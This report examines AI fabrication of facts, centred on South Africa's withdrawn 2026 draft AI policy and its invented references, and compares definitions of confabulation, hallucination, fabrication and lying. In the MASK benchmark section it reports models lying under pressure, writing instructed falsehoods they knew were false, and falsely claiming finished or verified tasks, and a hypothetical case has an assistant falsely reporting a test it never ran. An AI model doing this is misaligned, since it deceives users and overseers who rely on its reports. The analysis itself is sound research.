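# Fabrication of facts by AI systems as a harm to public integrity: definitions and measurement

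## How invented facts reach public documents

In April 2026 the South African government withdrew its draft national policy on artificial intelligence (AI) because its reference list named academic articles that do not exist. The minister responsible thought the most likely explanation was that an AI tool had produced them and nobody had checked them properly. An AI system fabricates when it presents as fact a source, event or other specific detail that does not exist or did not happen. Other official documents have contained fabrications, but Rest of World, a news outlet that covers technology outside the West, calls the South African draft the first one that a government has withdrawn because of them.

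### The South African draft

The Department of Communications and Digital Technologies published its 86-page *Draft South Africa National Artificial Intelligence (AI) Policy* (2026) in the Government Gazette on 10 April, after Cabinet had approved it, and invited comments by 10 June. The draft would have created an AI Ethics Board, an AI Safety Institute, an insurance fund for people harmed by AI systems, and several other new bodies. The department described its drafting process as "consultative, and evidence-based". Of the 67 entries in the reference list, 28 are submissions that companies, universities, public bodies and individuals made on an earlier framework. Most of the others are books, reports and journal articles.

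News24 reporters checked every reference in the government's draft AI policy and concluded that at least six were invented (*Govt’s draft AI policy cites fictitious references experts believe are AI hallucinations*, 2026). They printed five of them. One cites an "AI Policy Journal", which the reporters could not find. The other four cite real journals. The reporters checked the issue of the *Journal of African Law* given in one entry and found no such article. They wrote to the journals cited in the other three. The editors of the *South African Journal of Philosophy* and the *Journal of Ethics and Social Philosophy* replied that they had never published the articles, and the editor-in-chief of *AI & Society* could not locate the third.

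Six is a minimum because News24 could not establish the exact number. Johan Fourie, an economic historian at Stellenbosch University, checked three entries for the reporters and concluded that none exists. Techdirt describes a separate check by the researcher Damien Charlotin, whose software for finding nonexistent citations flagged at least four.

The department at first played down the problem, telling News24 that these "technical referencing matters" did not affect the draft's substance or integrity. That same weekend, the communications minister, Solly Malatsi, withdrew the draft. In a statement on 26 April, he said the failure was "not a mere technical issue" and had "compromised the integrity and credibility of the draft policy", according to SAnews' *Minister announces withdrawal of draft AI Policy* (2026). The department later agreed that the document's integrity had been compromised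 and blamed "irresponsible use of AI tools", as reported in BusinessTech's *Officials suspended over fake AI sources in government policy*.

A notice in the Gazette of 12 June made the withdrawal formal (ITWeb, 2026). By then the department had suspended two officials and was aiming to publish a new draft in January 2027. The redraft will now not be public before March 2027, according to Whitehead's *South Africans Won't See Redrafted AI Policy Before March 2027, Official Says* (2026). In late November the officials rewriting the policy told members of parliament that they had no mandate to brief them on it, according to TechCentral's *Officials leave MPs in the dark on South Africa's AI policy* (2026).

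### How a language model writes a reference

AI drafting tools are built around a language model, a program trained on a large amount of text to predict what comes next. Given the start of a passage, the model assigns a probability to every possible next piece of text, usually a word or part of a word. The system picks one of the more likely pieces, adds it to the passage and repeats this until the answer is complete. Chatbots such as ChatGPT work this way, and their models are trained further to give useful replies to questions.

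Much of what a language model predicts is correct because true statements recur in its training text. The phrase "the capital of France is" nearly always comes before "Paris", so the most likely continuation is also the correct one. But the same procedure also produces wrong answers, and a model on its own doesn't look anything up at any step.

Academic references suit this procedure unusually well because they follow a rigid pattern of surname, initial, year, title, journal, volume and pages, and the training text contains enormous numbers of them. When an article is famous, the model can learn its details as well as the pattern. Entry 37 in the South African list, a 2015 paper on deep learning in *Nature*, is cited so often that a model would very probably reproduce its details correctly. For a narrow topic with little literature, the model has the pattern but few of the facts.

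Entry 9 in the list cites a 2022 article by Burman and Sewpersadh in volume 41 of the *South African Journal of Philosophy*, pages 207 to 217. The journal is real, but the article does not exist. Each part of the citation is a likely continuation of the parts before it. The title, which concerns legal frameworks for AI in South Africa, has a colon in the middle, as academic titles often do, and eleven pages is an ordinary length for an article. The Next Web's *South Africa used AI to write its AI policy* explains that models predict what a citation should look like and do not look up papers. A separate research literature examines the harder question of why training leaves models inclined to supply a citation instead of indicating that they have none.

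A reader cannot tell the genuine entries in the list from the invented ones by how neat they are. One genuine entry, a chapter from a standard textbook on deep learning, lists two of its three authors by first name, as "Yoshua, B." and "Aaron, C.". Entry 27 merges two works from different publishers. The five entries that News24 printed are tidier than either. None of the five has a web address or a DOI (the permanent identifier that most journals now give their articles), while many of the genuine articles in the list do. That might have raised a question, but it is a weak clue, because many real works lack an identifier in a reference list and a model can invent an identifier as easily as a page number.

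A system with retrieval searches the web or a collection of documents and copies the passages it finds into the model's input before generating an answer. The model still writes by prediction, but the most likely continuation now depends on the retrieved text, and the system can link to its sources. A drafter who asked such a system for work on South African AI law would normally get articles that exist. The model can still misreport a passage or cite it for a claim it does not support. The search can also return a document that already contains a fabrication. The gazetted draft is now such a document, so someone who searches for Burman and Sewpersadh's article may well find a government publication that lists it.

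### Working definitions

Most of the people quoted on the South African case use the word "hallucination", the usual technical term for false or unsupported model output. The term covers fabrications, misrepresentations of real things and some plain errors, so it is too broad for exact discussion. Researchers disagree about how to separate these categories, but the following definitions are precise enough to use.

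| Term | Meaning | Example from government |
|---|---|---|
| Fabrication | Presenting as fact a specific detail, source or event that does not exist or did not happen | A draft policy cites an article that no journal ever published |
| Distortion | Misrepresenting something real, such as a source, a quotation, a date or the balance of evidence | A briefing says that auditors found fraud, when their report speaks only of missing receipts |
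| Factuality | Agreement between what a system says and the facts of the world | A benefits chatbot gives the pension age that the law actually sets |
| Faithfulness | Agreement between what a system says and the sources that it cites or that someone gave it | A summary of public comments attributes to each group only what that group wrote |
| Abstention | A system's declining to answer or saying that it does not know | Asked how many households a new grant will reach, a ministry's assistant replies that it does not know |
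| Reference answer | The answer that testers take as correct when they mark a system's output | Testers mark a tax chatbot against the rates in the current tax tables |
| Grader | The person or model that decides whether an output is correct or supported | A clerk opens each source in a white paper and decides whether it backs the sentence that cites it |

The entry for the *Journal of African Law* is a fabrication because the article it cites does not exist, even though the journal and issue are real. The entry for the textbook chapter is a small distortion because the chapter exists but its authors' names are the wrong way round. If an official had typed that entry, most people would call the error a slip.

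A summary can also be faithful to its source but factually wrong. Suppose an official asks an assistant to summarise the gazetted draft, and the summary says that the draft lists Burman and Sewpersadh among its sources. That statement is both faithful to the draft and true. If the summary adds that Burman and Sewpersadh published an article on the subject in 2022, it may still be faithful to the draft, but it is false.

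News24's check worked like a small test, with the journals' contents as the reference answers and the reporters and editors as graders. The quality of the result depended on both. An editor can confirm from the journal's own records that an article never appeared, which a failed Google Scholar search cannot establish because the article may just be hard to find.

### One reference from model to reader

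The account of how the Burman and Sewpersadh entry got into the draft is partly inference. Malatsi said the "most plausible explanation" was that AI-generated citations were included without proper verification, and the department was still investigating in June. Joburg ETC reports that Khusela Sangoni-Diko, who chairs parliament's communications committee, asked whether the suspended officials had translated a Chilean document from Spanish, including its fictitious references. Jordan-Dyani, answering for the department, replied that this was part of the investigation. Translation alone would hardly explain the entries that News24 printed, since four of the five have South Africa in the title. If they did come from a Chilean text, some person or program must have altered the references.

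According to the minister, a drafter first asked an AI tool for literature on the regulation of AI in South Africa. At this stage, the invented reference was only on the drafter's screen. A system that abstained would have replied that it could not provide such an article, and one with retrieval would probably have returned something real or nothing. Whoever chose the tool therefore influenced which result the drafter got.

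The drafter had the easiest opportunity to catch the mistake, when copying the entry into the document. Finding volume 41 on the journal's website and looking for page 207 would have been enough. An article on legal frameworks in a philosophy journal is also odd enough to deserve a check. The drafter also controlled what everyone who handled the document later would know about the references. Malatsi has acknowledged that the use of AI in compiling them was not properly disclosed, according to Polity's *South Africa targets January 2027 for revised AI policy after earlier withdrawal* (2026). Knowing that a chatbot supplied a list gives a reviewer reason to test it, since reviewers otherwise tend to assume that a colleague has read the works on it.

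*Hallucination-free (hopefully)* (Schutters, 2026) reports that Malatsi said in September that his side had given the department "very, very robust" comments, starting with the first version of the text. The quotation in the headline of another report that month, *'We Didn't Interrogate the Bibliography'* (Whitehead, 2026), partly explains why this feedback did not help, since reviewers can debate a policy's proposals for months without opening any of its sources.

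A spot check would have had a good chance of finding an invented entry, and one would have been enough to justify checking the rest. If six of the 67 entries were invented, a reviewer who looked up ten at random would have found at least one of the six about 64 per cent of the time. The reviewer could have left out the 28 submissions, because the department had received those itself. Looking up ten of the other 39 entries at random would have exposed a fabrication about 85 per cent of the time, assuming that all six were among them.

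The government's last chance to catch the entry in private was just before publication. Cabinet approved the text, Malatsi signed the notice on 9 April, and the Gazette published it the next day. The person who signs can ask for the name of someone who has opened every source, and hold the document back until there is one, without having to check the references personally. South African politicians have argued over how senior the people responsible are. Phumzile van Damme, a former shadow minister of communications, rejected blaming a junior official and held both the department and the ministry at fault, TechCentral reported.

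Readers caught the false reference about two weeks after publication. News24's reporters asked Dominic Griffiths, the managing editor of the *South African Journal of Philosophy*, about it, and he told them that nobody called Burman had ever published there. Any of the officials could have sent him the same query. In the meantime, people preparing comments on the draft had good reason to treat the entry as real, because it had appeared in the Gazette with Cabinet's approval.

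Moonstone's *AI policy rewrite begins as department traces source of fake references* reports that the department is writing internal rules on when staff may use AI, what checks should apply and who answers for the output. The department has also appointed a panel of seven experts, whose tasks include replacing the flawed citations. This will need some care, because a source the panel finds in 2026 may well support a proposal in the draft, but the drafters did not have it when they wrote the proposal.

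## Fabrication, error, guessing and lying

South Africa's communications department at first treated the invented references as a technical matter and later blamed irresponsible use of AI. A technical matter sounds like a clerical slip, while irresponsible use sounds like misconduct by a person. Standards bodies, research regulators, philosophers and computer scientists also disagree about where error ends and something worse begins. Their disagreements show up best on hard cases. Suppose that a ministry's AI assistant produces these six outputs:

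- An invented study: it cites the article by Burman and Sewpersadh that no journal ever published.
- A real study with the wrong year: it dates the 2015 *Nature* paper on deep learning to 2016.
- An unsupported claim that happens to be true: with nothing to go on, it writes that a rural clinic has 14 beds, and the clinic does have 14.
- A myth repeated from training text: it states that people use only ten per cent of their brains.
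- Fiction written on request: for a staff training course, it writes a story about a minister who never existed.
- A false report of a test: it reports that it opened every link in a reference list and that all of them worked, when it opened none.

### NIST's confabulation

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) defines "confabulation" as the production of "confidently stated but erroneous or false content" that may mislead or deceive users. The definition appears in the generative AI volume of its *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2024).

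The falsity condition excludes the 14 beds because the number is right. Confidence here refers to the wording of an answer, not the probability that the model assigned to it. An assistant that writes "there may be an article by Burman on this" has arguably not confabulated, even though the article does not exist. Reference lists do not include such hedges, so an invented entry always looks confident.

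The last condition is weak, because almost any false statement may mislead somebody. A wrong year, for example, could send a reader to the wrong volume of a journal. The condition matters mainly for fiction, since an official who asked for a story knows that the minister in it is imaginary. NIST omits it from its longer account of confabulation, which requires only that a system confidently present false content in response to a prompt. NIST acknowledges in a footnote that non-factual content can be desirable in audio, images and video, but doesn't mention written stories. Read strictly, the longer account would make the training-course story a confabulation, which NIST presumably didn't intend.

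The longer account also covers two kinds of output that need not be false. The first is output that diverges from the prompt or other input, as when an official asks an assistant for a one-page summary and it writes three accurate pages. The second is output that contradicts something the system generated earlier in the same context, though the later statement may be the true one. If an assistant reports that it opened every link and then, when the official asks again, admits that it opened none, the correction is also a confabulation under NIST's wording. An office that counted confabulations this way would count invented sources, overlong summaries and honest corrections together.

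NIST treats "hallucination" and "fabrication" as colloquial names for confabulation. It notes in a footnote that some commenters objected that both words attribute human characteristics to things that are not human, which is itself a risk because it affects how people use the systems. The objection is reasonable, but it also applies to "confabulation", which doctors use for patients with damaged memories who fill the gaps with invented recollections and believe them.

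### Hallucination and guessing

Computer scientists have mostly kept the word "hallucination" and divided hallucinations into types. Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, adopt a division from a survey by Huang and colleagues into factuality errors and faithfulness errors, which include departures from the user's instructions. Shao (2025), in *Beyond Misinformation*, reports that another survey, by Zhang and colleagues, has three types: output that deviates from the user's input, contradicts the earlier context or fails to match established facts. NIST's account includes nearly the same types, but counts false content only if it is stated confidently.

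On this view, the invented study, the wrong year and the myth are all factuality errors. The false report about the links is a faithfulness error if the session record, which is part of the model's input, shows that no link was opened. The claim about the clinic counts as factual, but it would be a faithfulness error if the official had told the assistant to use only the attached documents and none of them gave the number of beds.

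These categories describe a model's output but not how the model arrived at it. A guess is an answer given without adequate grounds, whether or not it is right, and some researchers have tried to detect guessing directly. Farquhar and colleagues, whose work Terven and colleagues summarise, use "confabulation" only for arbitrary wrong answers, a much narrower sense than NIST's. They ask a model the same question several times, group the answers that mean the same thing, and measure how widely the answers vary by calculating the entropy, H = −Σ p log₂ p, where p is the share of answers in each group. If a model is asked ten times who wrote an obscure article and gives ten different names, each group has a share of 0.1 and the entropy is about 3.3 bits, whereas it would be zero if all ten names were the same.

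The myth about the brain would probably score close to zero, because a model that had absorbed it would repeat it every time. As Terven and colleagues note, methods that look for disagreement between answers can miss consistent errors. The clinic's beds are the reverse case, since the assistant guessed and was right. Guessing and falsity therefore overlap only partly, and scattered answers are better evidence that the next answer may be wrong than that any particular one is.

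### Fabrication in research misconduct rules

Researchers had a definition of fabrication long before chatbots. The current US version is in *Public Health Service Policies on Research Misconduct* (2024), the Department of Health and Human Services regulation (42 CFR Part 93) for the health research it funds. The regulation defines fabrication as "making up data or results and recording or reporting them". Falsification is a separate offence, which covers manipulating materials or equipment, and changing or omitting data so that the record misrepresents the research.

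This definition of fabrication mentions neither intent nor falsity. A researcher who invents a clinic's bed count for a table has made up data, even if a later visit shows that the number was right. NIST's definition would not cover this case. The difference makes sense because a research record is supposed to show what somebody observed, and nobody had observed the number of beds.

Intent matters at a later step, when an institution or HHS decides whether a person committed misconduct. Such a finding requires a significant departure from the accepted practices of the research community. The person must also have acted intentionally, knowingly or recklessly, and the evidence must make the allegation more likely true than not. Honest error is not misconduct. HHS proposed to define the term but dropped the definition after several commenters said it would not make the rule clearer, so each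 institution has to judge what counts as honest error.

Recklessness is the most relevant standard for AI output. One way to act recklessly is to report results "with indifference to a known risk of fabrication". A scientist who knows that chatbots invent studies and pastes in their output unchecked would seem to meet that standard. Because the risk has to be known, a scientist who had never heard of the problem would not meet it, though such ignorance is less plausible now than it was in 2022. The software itself cannot be guilty, since the regulation defines the respondent in a misconduct case as an individual.

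The false report about the links is close to what the rule was written for, because it gives results of a test that nobody ran. An invented study fits if the text also describes its findings. A bare reference fits less well, because a citation is not obviously data or a result. The wrong year would normally count as honest error, and the person who repeated the myth did not make it up. The regulation covers only research with US Public Health Service support, so it would not bind South African officials, but its separation of the act from the guilt is still useful elsewhere.

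### Indifference to truth

The philosopher Harry Frankfurt argued in *On Bullshit* (a 1986 essay that became a book in 2005) that a liar has to keep track of the truth to lead people away from it, whereas a bullshitter does not care whether a statement is true. Hicks, Humphries and Slater applied this idea to language models in *ChatGPT is bullshit* (2024). They distinguish hard bullshit, where the speaker intends to mislead the audience about the speaker's agenda, from soft bullshit, where the speaker is indifferent to truth but has no such intention. They argue that ChatGPT produces at least soft bullshit.

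They object to the term "hallucination" because it suggests an occasional lapse of perception, whereas the model produces true and false statements by the same process. This explains what is wrong with the answer about the clinic, which the accuracy-based definitions do not flag. The official who relied on that answer was lucky that it was true, and had no better grounds for trusting it than someone who relied on the invented study.

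The argument is too broad. If every output of a language model is bullshit, then so is a model's statement that Paris is the capital of France, and the term cannot help a reviewer pick out the bad entries in a reference list. Fiction is also an awkward case, since novelists are indifferent to the literal truth of their sentences and readers don't object.

A system's indifference to truth can also depend on its design. Terven and colleagues trained a separate component to estimate whether a model's answer was correct and to withhold answers that were probably wrong. On one set of trivia questions, the system with this component answered 30.9 per cent of questions, compared with 20.2 per cent for a simpler confidence filter. The share of wrong answers among those it gave fell from 23.0 to 14.5 per cent. Such a system behaves differently depending on whether an answer is likely to be true, whether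 or not it can care about truth. On a second set of questions, however, the penalties for its wrong answers outweighed the credit for its correct ones, so it would have scored better by never answering.

### Lying and the MASK benchmark

A person lies when they say something they believe is false and intend the listener to accept it as true. Unlike the definitions based on accuracy, this one depends on what the speaker believes, so a person who repeats a falsehood they believe is mistaken but honest.

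Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *The MASK Benchmark*, turned this definition into a test for language models, with a set of 1,500 examples. Each example concerns a proposition with a known answer, such as the US poverty rate in 2020, which was 11.4 per cent. The test compares three things: the model's belief (B), its statement under pressure (S) and the truth (T). It works as follows:

1. The testers give the model a prompt, written by a person, that creates a reason to misstate the proposition. A system might be drafting a press statement, for instance. The reply supplies S.
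2. They ask about the same proposition three times in neutral terms. For yes-or-no propositions they add two indirect questions, to check that the answers hang together. Consistent answers supply B.
3. A second language model, acting as grader, reads the replies and extracts the position that each one takes on the proposition.
4. A program compares the results. The model has lied if S differs from B, and it is inaccurate if B differs from T.

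A model can score high on either honesty or accuracy and low on the other. One that believes the brain myth and repeats it under pressure is honest but inaccurate. If it believes the myth but denies it under pressure, it has lied, even though its statement is true.

Ren and colleagues define a model's "belief" as the answer it gives consistently when nothing pushes it to say otherwise. They do not claim to have settled whether models believe things as people do. They treat intent more loosely. They wrote scenarios in which the output could plausibly deceive someone, but did not check separately whether the model aimed to deceive. When a user asks outright for disinformation and the model supplies it, one could argue that the intent to deceive is the user's.

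They tested 30 models. Among the ten whose lying rates they list, Claude 3.7 Sonnet lied least often (26.6 per cent of examples) and Grok 2 most often (63.0 per cent). Across 27 models, those trained with more computing power were more accurate (a rank correlation of 0.87) and tended to be less honest (−0.60). This is good evidence that honesty and accuracy are different properties, and that a high score on a test of facts is a poor guide to how often a model lies. The automatic verdicts matched human labelling on 86.4 per cent of a sample of 150, so small differences between models are weak evidence that one lies more than another.

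Scores have since risen substantially. On Scale Labs' *MASK* leaderboard, which uses 500 unpublished examples, honesty scores ranged from about 42 to 96 per cent in October 2026. The score is the share of examples on which a model did not lie, so evasive replies and cases where the model has no stable belief receive full credit. These make up roughly 25 to 35 per cent of responses, according to Scale Labs. A model that scored 96 per cent, with 30 per cent of its responses in these categories, would have stated its belief plainly on only 66 per cent of the examples.

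Progress has not been steady either, and a model can get worse on one kind of dishonesty while improving on another. Claude Mythos Preview reached 95.4 per cent on MASK in early 2026, according to the web summary *Honesty & Hallucinations*. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, published in September, reports a lower rate for that model than for the Claude models released since Mythos Preview. Mythos 5.1 more often wrote false claims when instructed to, such as that the moon landing was faked. Its written reasoning identified the claims as false, but it complied partly because it classed them as "low-harm". The *System Card* also reports that Mythos 5.1 less often claimed to have finished tasks that it had not finished.

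The moon-landing replies are also close to fiction. Ren and colleagues excluded obvious role-play from the benchmark because a story deceives nobody, but an instruction to promote a conspiracy theory might be read as either an invitation to role-play or a request for propaganda.

MASK has a bigger limitation for invented references, because a model could in principle invent every entry in a bibliography and still get a perfect honesty score. A model asked neutrally whether Burman and Sewpersadh published an article in 2022 might answer yes on one attempt and no on the next. MASK would then record that the model had no belief, and would not count its citation of the article as a lie.

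The false report about the links is a better candidate for lying, because the assistant's own record shows what it did. If it admits under neutral questioning that it opened no links, then by the benchmark's definition its report contradicted its belief. Anthropic's audit measures false claims that a task is complete or verified separately from intentional deception of users.

### Whether a system without intent can fabricate

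Some people object that the word "fabrication" can never apply to a language model. They argue that only someone who knows they have no evidence can make something up. In their view, a language model has no knowledge or purposes, so an invented reference is a malfunction, comparable to a misprint. They also worry that saying the system fabricated a source may suggest that the system is to blame, rather than the official who published it.

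The claim that models never know anything has become harder to defend. When a model identifies a statement as false in its reasoning but asserts it in its answer, "malfunction" seems the wrong word. But most invented references probably do not arise this way, so the claim still needs an answer for ordinary cases.

The usual reply is to define fabrication by the product, so that an output is a fabrication if it presents as fact something that is not real and that nothing the system drew on attested to. The US research rule already works this way up to a point, because it defines the act without mentioning a state of mind and treats the person's state of mind separately. The practical worry is then much weaker, because calling an entry fabricated doesn't settle who is responsible for it. The South African journal editors used a product test when they checked their own records, so they didn't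 need to know whether a chatbot, a dishonest official or a careless translator had produced the entries.

Everything a language model writes has some basis in its training text, and the pattern of journal citations made the Burman entry likely. "Lack of basis" here means that there was no evidence for the particular article. If another assistant finds the withdrawn draft online and copies the entry into a new document, it has a source for the article, even though the article still does not exist. This difference matters to an engineer trying to fix the second assistant, which went wrong by trusting a bad document, but not to a reader who only wants to know whether the reference is real.

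The basis condition also separates fabrication from inherited error. Many myths concern events that never happened, so a test of existence alone would count a model's repetition of them as fabrication. Under the basis condition, they count as errors because the model took them from what people had written. However, outsiders can seldom check this condition because developers rarely publish their training text, whereas anyone with access to the journal can check existence by looking for page 207.

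Communication researchers face a similar problem, because much of their work on false information assumes that a person is behind it. *New sources of inaccuracy?* (Shao, 2025), a commentary in the Harvard Kennedy School's *Misinformation Review*, proposes treating AI hallucinations as a distinct form of misinformation. Shao defines misinformation broadly, as any content that contradicts the best available evidence, and arranges inaccuracies by how much control people had over them. Deliberate deepfakes are at one end and hallucinations are at the other, because a user may write the prompt but does not choose the falsehood. Shao argues for a separate category mainly because remedies such as fact-checking and reminders to think about accuracy often assume a communicator with beliefs or motives.

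The proposal is more convincing about remedies than about definitions. If misinformation includes honest mistakes, which are also unintentional, then lack of intent cannot be what sets AI hallucinations apart. They differ from human mistakes in their cause, and therefore in what might help. Developers can change a model's training data or add a check on its output, but they cannot appeal to its conscience. Shao's opening example also shows how broad the category of AI hallucination is. In February 2025, Google's AI Overview presented an April Fools' story about microscopic bees powering computers as fact. The system did not invent the story but distorted an existing source by treating satire as reporting.

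The scale of human control is also hard to apply to official documents. People had complete control over whether the Burman entry appeared in the Government Gazette, but almost none over its details.

### Verdicts on the six cases

The verdicts below assume that the assistant states each claim without hedging and that readers take everything except the story as fact. The verdicts under the research rule also assume that the output appears in research the rule covers.

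| Definition | Invented study | Real study, wrong year | Unsupported but true | Repeated myth | Requested fiction | Test never run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confabulation (NIST) | Yes | Yes | Only if it departs from the input | Yes | No, if the risk of misleading counts | Yes |
| Hallucination (technical surveys) | Yes | Yes | Only if it departs from the input | Yes | No | Yes |
| Fabrication (HHS) | Yes, if it reports findings | No | Yes | No | No | Yes |
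| Bullshit (Hicks, Humphries and Slater) | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Unclear | Yes |
| Lying (Ren and colleagues) | Usually no | Usually no | Usually no | No | No | Yes, if neutral questions bring out an admission |
| AI hallucination as misinformation (Shao) | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Unclear | Yes |
| Fabrication (product without basis) | Yes | No, a distortion | No, a lucky guess | No, an error | No | Yes |

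NIST's broad definition suits an organisation that is listing risks before it adopts a system, when missing a risk is worse than counting one twice. It is a poor basis for comparing error rates. The surveys' split between factuality and faithfulness works better for that, because each type of error needs its own test. Shao's category is meant for people who study how falsehoods spread and what might stop them. The bullshit argument is most useful as a reason not to rely on an answer before anyone has checked it. MASK is a narrower test of whether a system will contradict what it otherwise maintains, which matters most where someone has a motive to make the system mislead the public.

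Someone auditing a government document needs the definition based on the product. It distinguishes the invented article from the wrong year, and in most cases the auditor can apply it by looking for the source. If the audit finds an invention, officials at a disciplinary hearing can then consider whether the person responsible knew of the risk and ignored it, which is also the test in the research rule. Neither the audit nor the hearing would catch the clinic's 14 beds in a policy paper. To catch that, the auditor would have to ask where the number came from. This is closer to what NIST calls information integrity, under which readers can trace information to its sources.

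## What governments mean by integrity

South Africa's communications department and its minister at first disagreed about whether the invented references had harmed the draft policy's integrity. Both could have been right, because governments use "integrity" in three senses. Data integrity, a term from information security, means that nobody has improperly altered a record. Information integrity concerns whether the public can rely on the information it gets. Public integrity concerns the conduct of public bodies and their officials.

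### Records, information and conduct

The security sense is the narrowest. NIST uses it when discussing cyberattacks. Securing an AI system includes protecting the integrity of its code, training data and weights (the numbers a model learns in training). An attacker who plants false material in the training data violates integrity in this sense. *AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026) applies the word to whole AI systems, which have integrity if they are free from secret or unauthorised modifications that could compromise their behaviour.

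An invented reference passes this test. Nobody has suggested that anyone tampered with the South African draft after Cabinet approved it, or that a hacker interfered with the AI tool. If a hacker had replaced the Burman and Sewpersadh entry on the Gazette's website with a real article, the draft would have become more accurate but lost its data integrity.

Public integrity can also fail while every record is accurate, as when an official gives a contract to a relative and files truthful paperwork about it. In the OECD's *Generative AI for anti-corruption and integrity in government*, "integrity actors" are anti-corruption agencies, audit institutions and similar bodies. (The OECD, the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development, is an intergovernmental body of mostly wealthy countries.)

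One act can violate all three. iTnews' *Vic regulator databases manipulated, misused* reports that the anti-corruption commission of the Australian state of Victoria had information that regulators might be manipulating data to meet performance targets. An official who backdates a licence decision to meet a target, for example, has improperly altered a record and put the agency's image before the public interest. If the agency publishes its processing times, the official has also misled everyone who reads them.

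Writers on AI sometimes shift from one sense of "integrity" to another. *Artificial Insecurity*, a blog series by the digital rights organisation Access Now, is about the security practices behind AI tools. Its first part covers confidentiality. Its second covers "information integrity", rather than the data integrity a security specialist would expect next, and opens with people who ask ChatGPT about their health and whether they can trust it. A security audit could not settle that, because a chatbot can give a false answer even if nobody has tampered with it.

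### Three definitions of information integrity

NIST's definition comes from the National Science and Technology Council's *Roadmap for Researchers on Priorities Related to Information Integrity Research and Development* (2022), a White House document meant to guide federally funded research. The roadmap defines information integrity as a "spectrum" of information, together with the ways in which people create, exchange and consume it. Information at the high end is accurate, reliable and trustworthy, and readers can verify it and trace it to its original sources. It separates fact from fiction, opinion and inference, and shows what is uncertain and how thoroughly it has been vetted. It also has a clear chain of custody and gives some idea of when it may go out of date.

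NIST repeats nearly all of this but omits the condition that any signs of how many people support a claim must be genuine. An AI summary of public comments that invented ten supporters for a proposal would violate that condition. Neither document is binding, as the National Science and Technology Council states that its roadmap is not a policy directive and NIST's framework is voluntary.

The OECD's *Recommendation of the Council on Information Integrity*, adopted on 17 December 2024, defines information integrity as the result of an environment that promotes access to "accurate, reliable, evidence-based, and plural information sources". Such an environment also exposes people to diverse ideas and helps them make informed choices and exercise their rights. The OECD counts content as information only once it reaches the public or a large group. The Burman entry therefore became information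 only when the Gazette published it. A confidential briefing to a minister would not count as information, even if it cited many invented sources.

The United Nations took a broader view in its *Global Principles for Information Integrity* (2024). Information integrity, it wrote, entails a "pluralistic information space that champions human rights, peaceful societies, and a sustainable future". Its five principles are societal trust and resilience; healthy incentives; public empowerment; independent, free and pluralistic media; and transparency and research. Accuracy appears in the principle on trust, which the UN describes as people's confidence that the information they access is reliable and accurate. This confidence is not the same as accuracy, because readers can also be confident in false information.

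The table compares the properties in the three texts and shows how each applies to the Burman entry. The UN column covers the UN's definition and its five principles.

| Property | NIST | OECD | UN | Does the Burman entry violate it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Yes | Yes | Only through trust | Yes, because the article does not exist |
| Traceable sources | Yes | Partly ("evidence-based") | No | Yes, because the citation leads to nothing |
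| Fact kept apart from fiction, opinion and inference | Yes | No | No | Yes, because it looks like the genuine entries |
| Stated uncertainty | Yes | No | No | Yes, because nothing marks it as doubtful |
| Openness about vetting | Yes | No | No | Yes, because readers could not tell that nobody had checked it properly |
| Clear chain of custody | Yes | No | No | Yes, because the department was still investigating its origin in June |
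| Some idea of when it may go out of date | Yes | No | No | No |
| Plurality of sources and ideas | No | Yes | Yes | Not visibly, because it makes the list look more varied |
| Support for people's rights | No | Yes | Yes | Not directly |

Plurality differs from the other properties because fabrication can appear to increase it. An invented article makes it look as if more scholars have joined a debate, so a measure that counts the sources in a policy would treat the article as added plurality. Plurality protects the public only if somebody has already confirmed that the sources exist.

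NIST's properties suit an auditor best because they apply to a single document or even a sentence. However, NIST does not say how many of these properties a document can lack before its integrity counts as low. The OECD and UN texts describe a whole society's supply of information, which one false citation hardly changes, so they are more useful for judging a country's media policy than a ministry's bibliography.

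### Two risks in NIST's list

NIST lists twelve risks of generative AI (systems that produce text, images or other content). Confabulation, its word for confidently stated falsehoods, is number 2, and information integrity is number 8. In a footnote, NIST suggests one way to sort the risks into three groups, based partly on an international scientific report published by the UK government: malfunction, misuse by humans, and effects on society. It places confabulation only under malfunction, with other technical faults of the model, and information integrity only under misuse, with help for people who want to build chemical or biological weapons. Some risks cut across the groups, and NIST places data privacy in all three.

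Most of NIST's examples of damage to information integrity involve misuse, such as propaganda, impersonation, and a synthetic image of an explosion at the Pentagon that caused a brief drop in the stock market. The South African drafters did not misuse AI in this way if, as the minister thinks, they failed to check what an AI tool gave them.

NIST's fuller account of information integrity does cover such people. It begins with the "unintentional production or dissemination" of false or misleading content, which generative AI makes easier "at scale", particularly when the content comes from confabulations. If someone unknowingly passes on a falsehood that a model produced, it becomes misinformation. NIST's text therefore describes a malfunction leading to a loss of information integrity without any misuse. It gives no threshold for "at scale", so it is unclear whether a single invented reference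 would count if it appeared in a widely read document such as a government gazette.

The grouping matters in practice because NIST matches each risk to the features of trustworthy AI that it threatens. It matches both confabulation and information integrity to safety, validity and reliability, and to whether people can explain and interpret a system's output, but it matches only information integrity to accountability and transparency. An agency that treated invented references purely as confabulation would examine the reliability of its AI tool, and might never ask who had approved the document or whether readers knew that AI had helped to write it. NIST warns about invented citations under confabulation, noting that they can make people trust a wrong answer more. Under its own definition, they are just as much a problem of information integrity, because they break the link between a claim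 and its source.

The White House roadmap uses a term that would have avoided this split, "corrupted information", for content that is inaccurate, misleading, deceptive or inauthentically amplified and that may cause harm, whatever its author or distributor intended. The roadmap says it adopted the term because no existing umbrella term was found for potential harm regardless of intent. It calls the deliberate part "manipulated information". A reference that a chatbot invented and one that an official forged would both be corrupted information if they could cause harm, but only the forged one would be manipulated. NIST kept the older terms, misinformation and disinformation, which sort falsehoods by intent first.

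### Objections to the term

Bot Populi's *UN Global Principles on Information Integrity*, a critical commentary, calls information integrity a "highly contested" term. It contrasts the UN's definition with a narrower one in an earlier policy brief by the UN Secretary-General, which equated information integrity with the accuracy, consistency and reliability of information. The UN moved from a definition an auditor could apply to a document to one about the kind of society information should serve. The Burman entry plainly fails the earlier definition, but to show that it fails the later one, somebody would have to argue that a false citation in a draft policy makes the information space less pluralistic or harms human rights.

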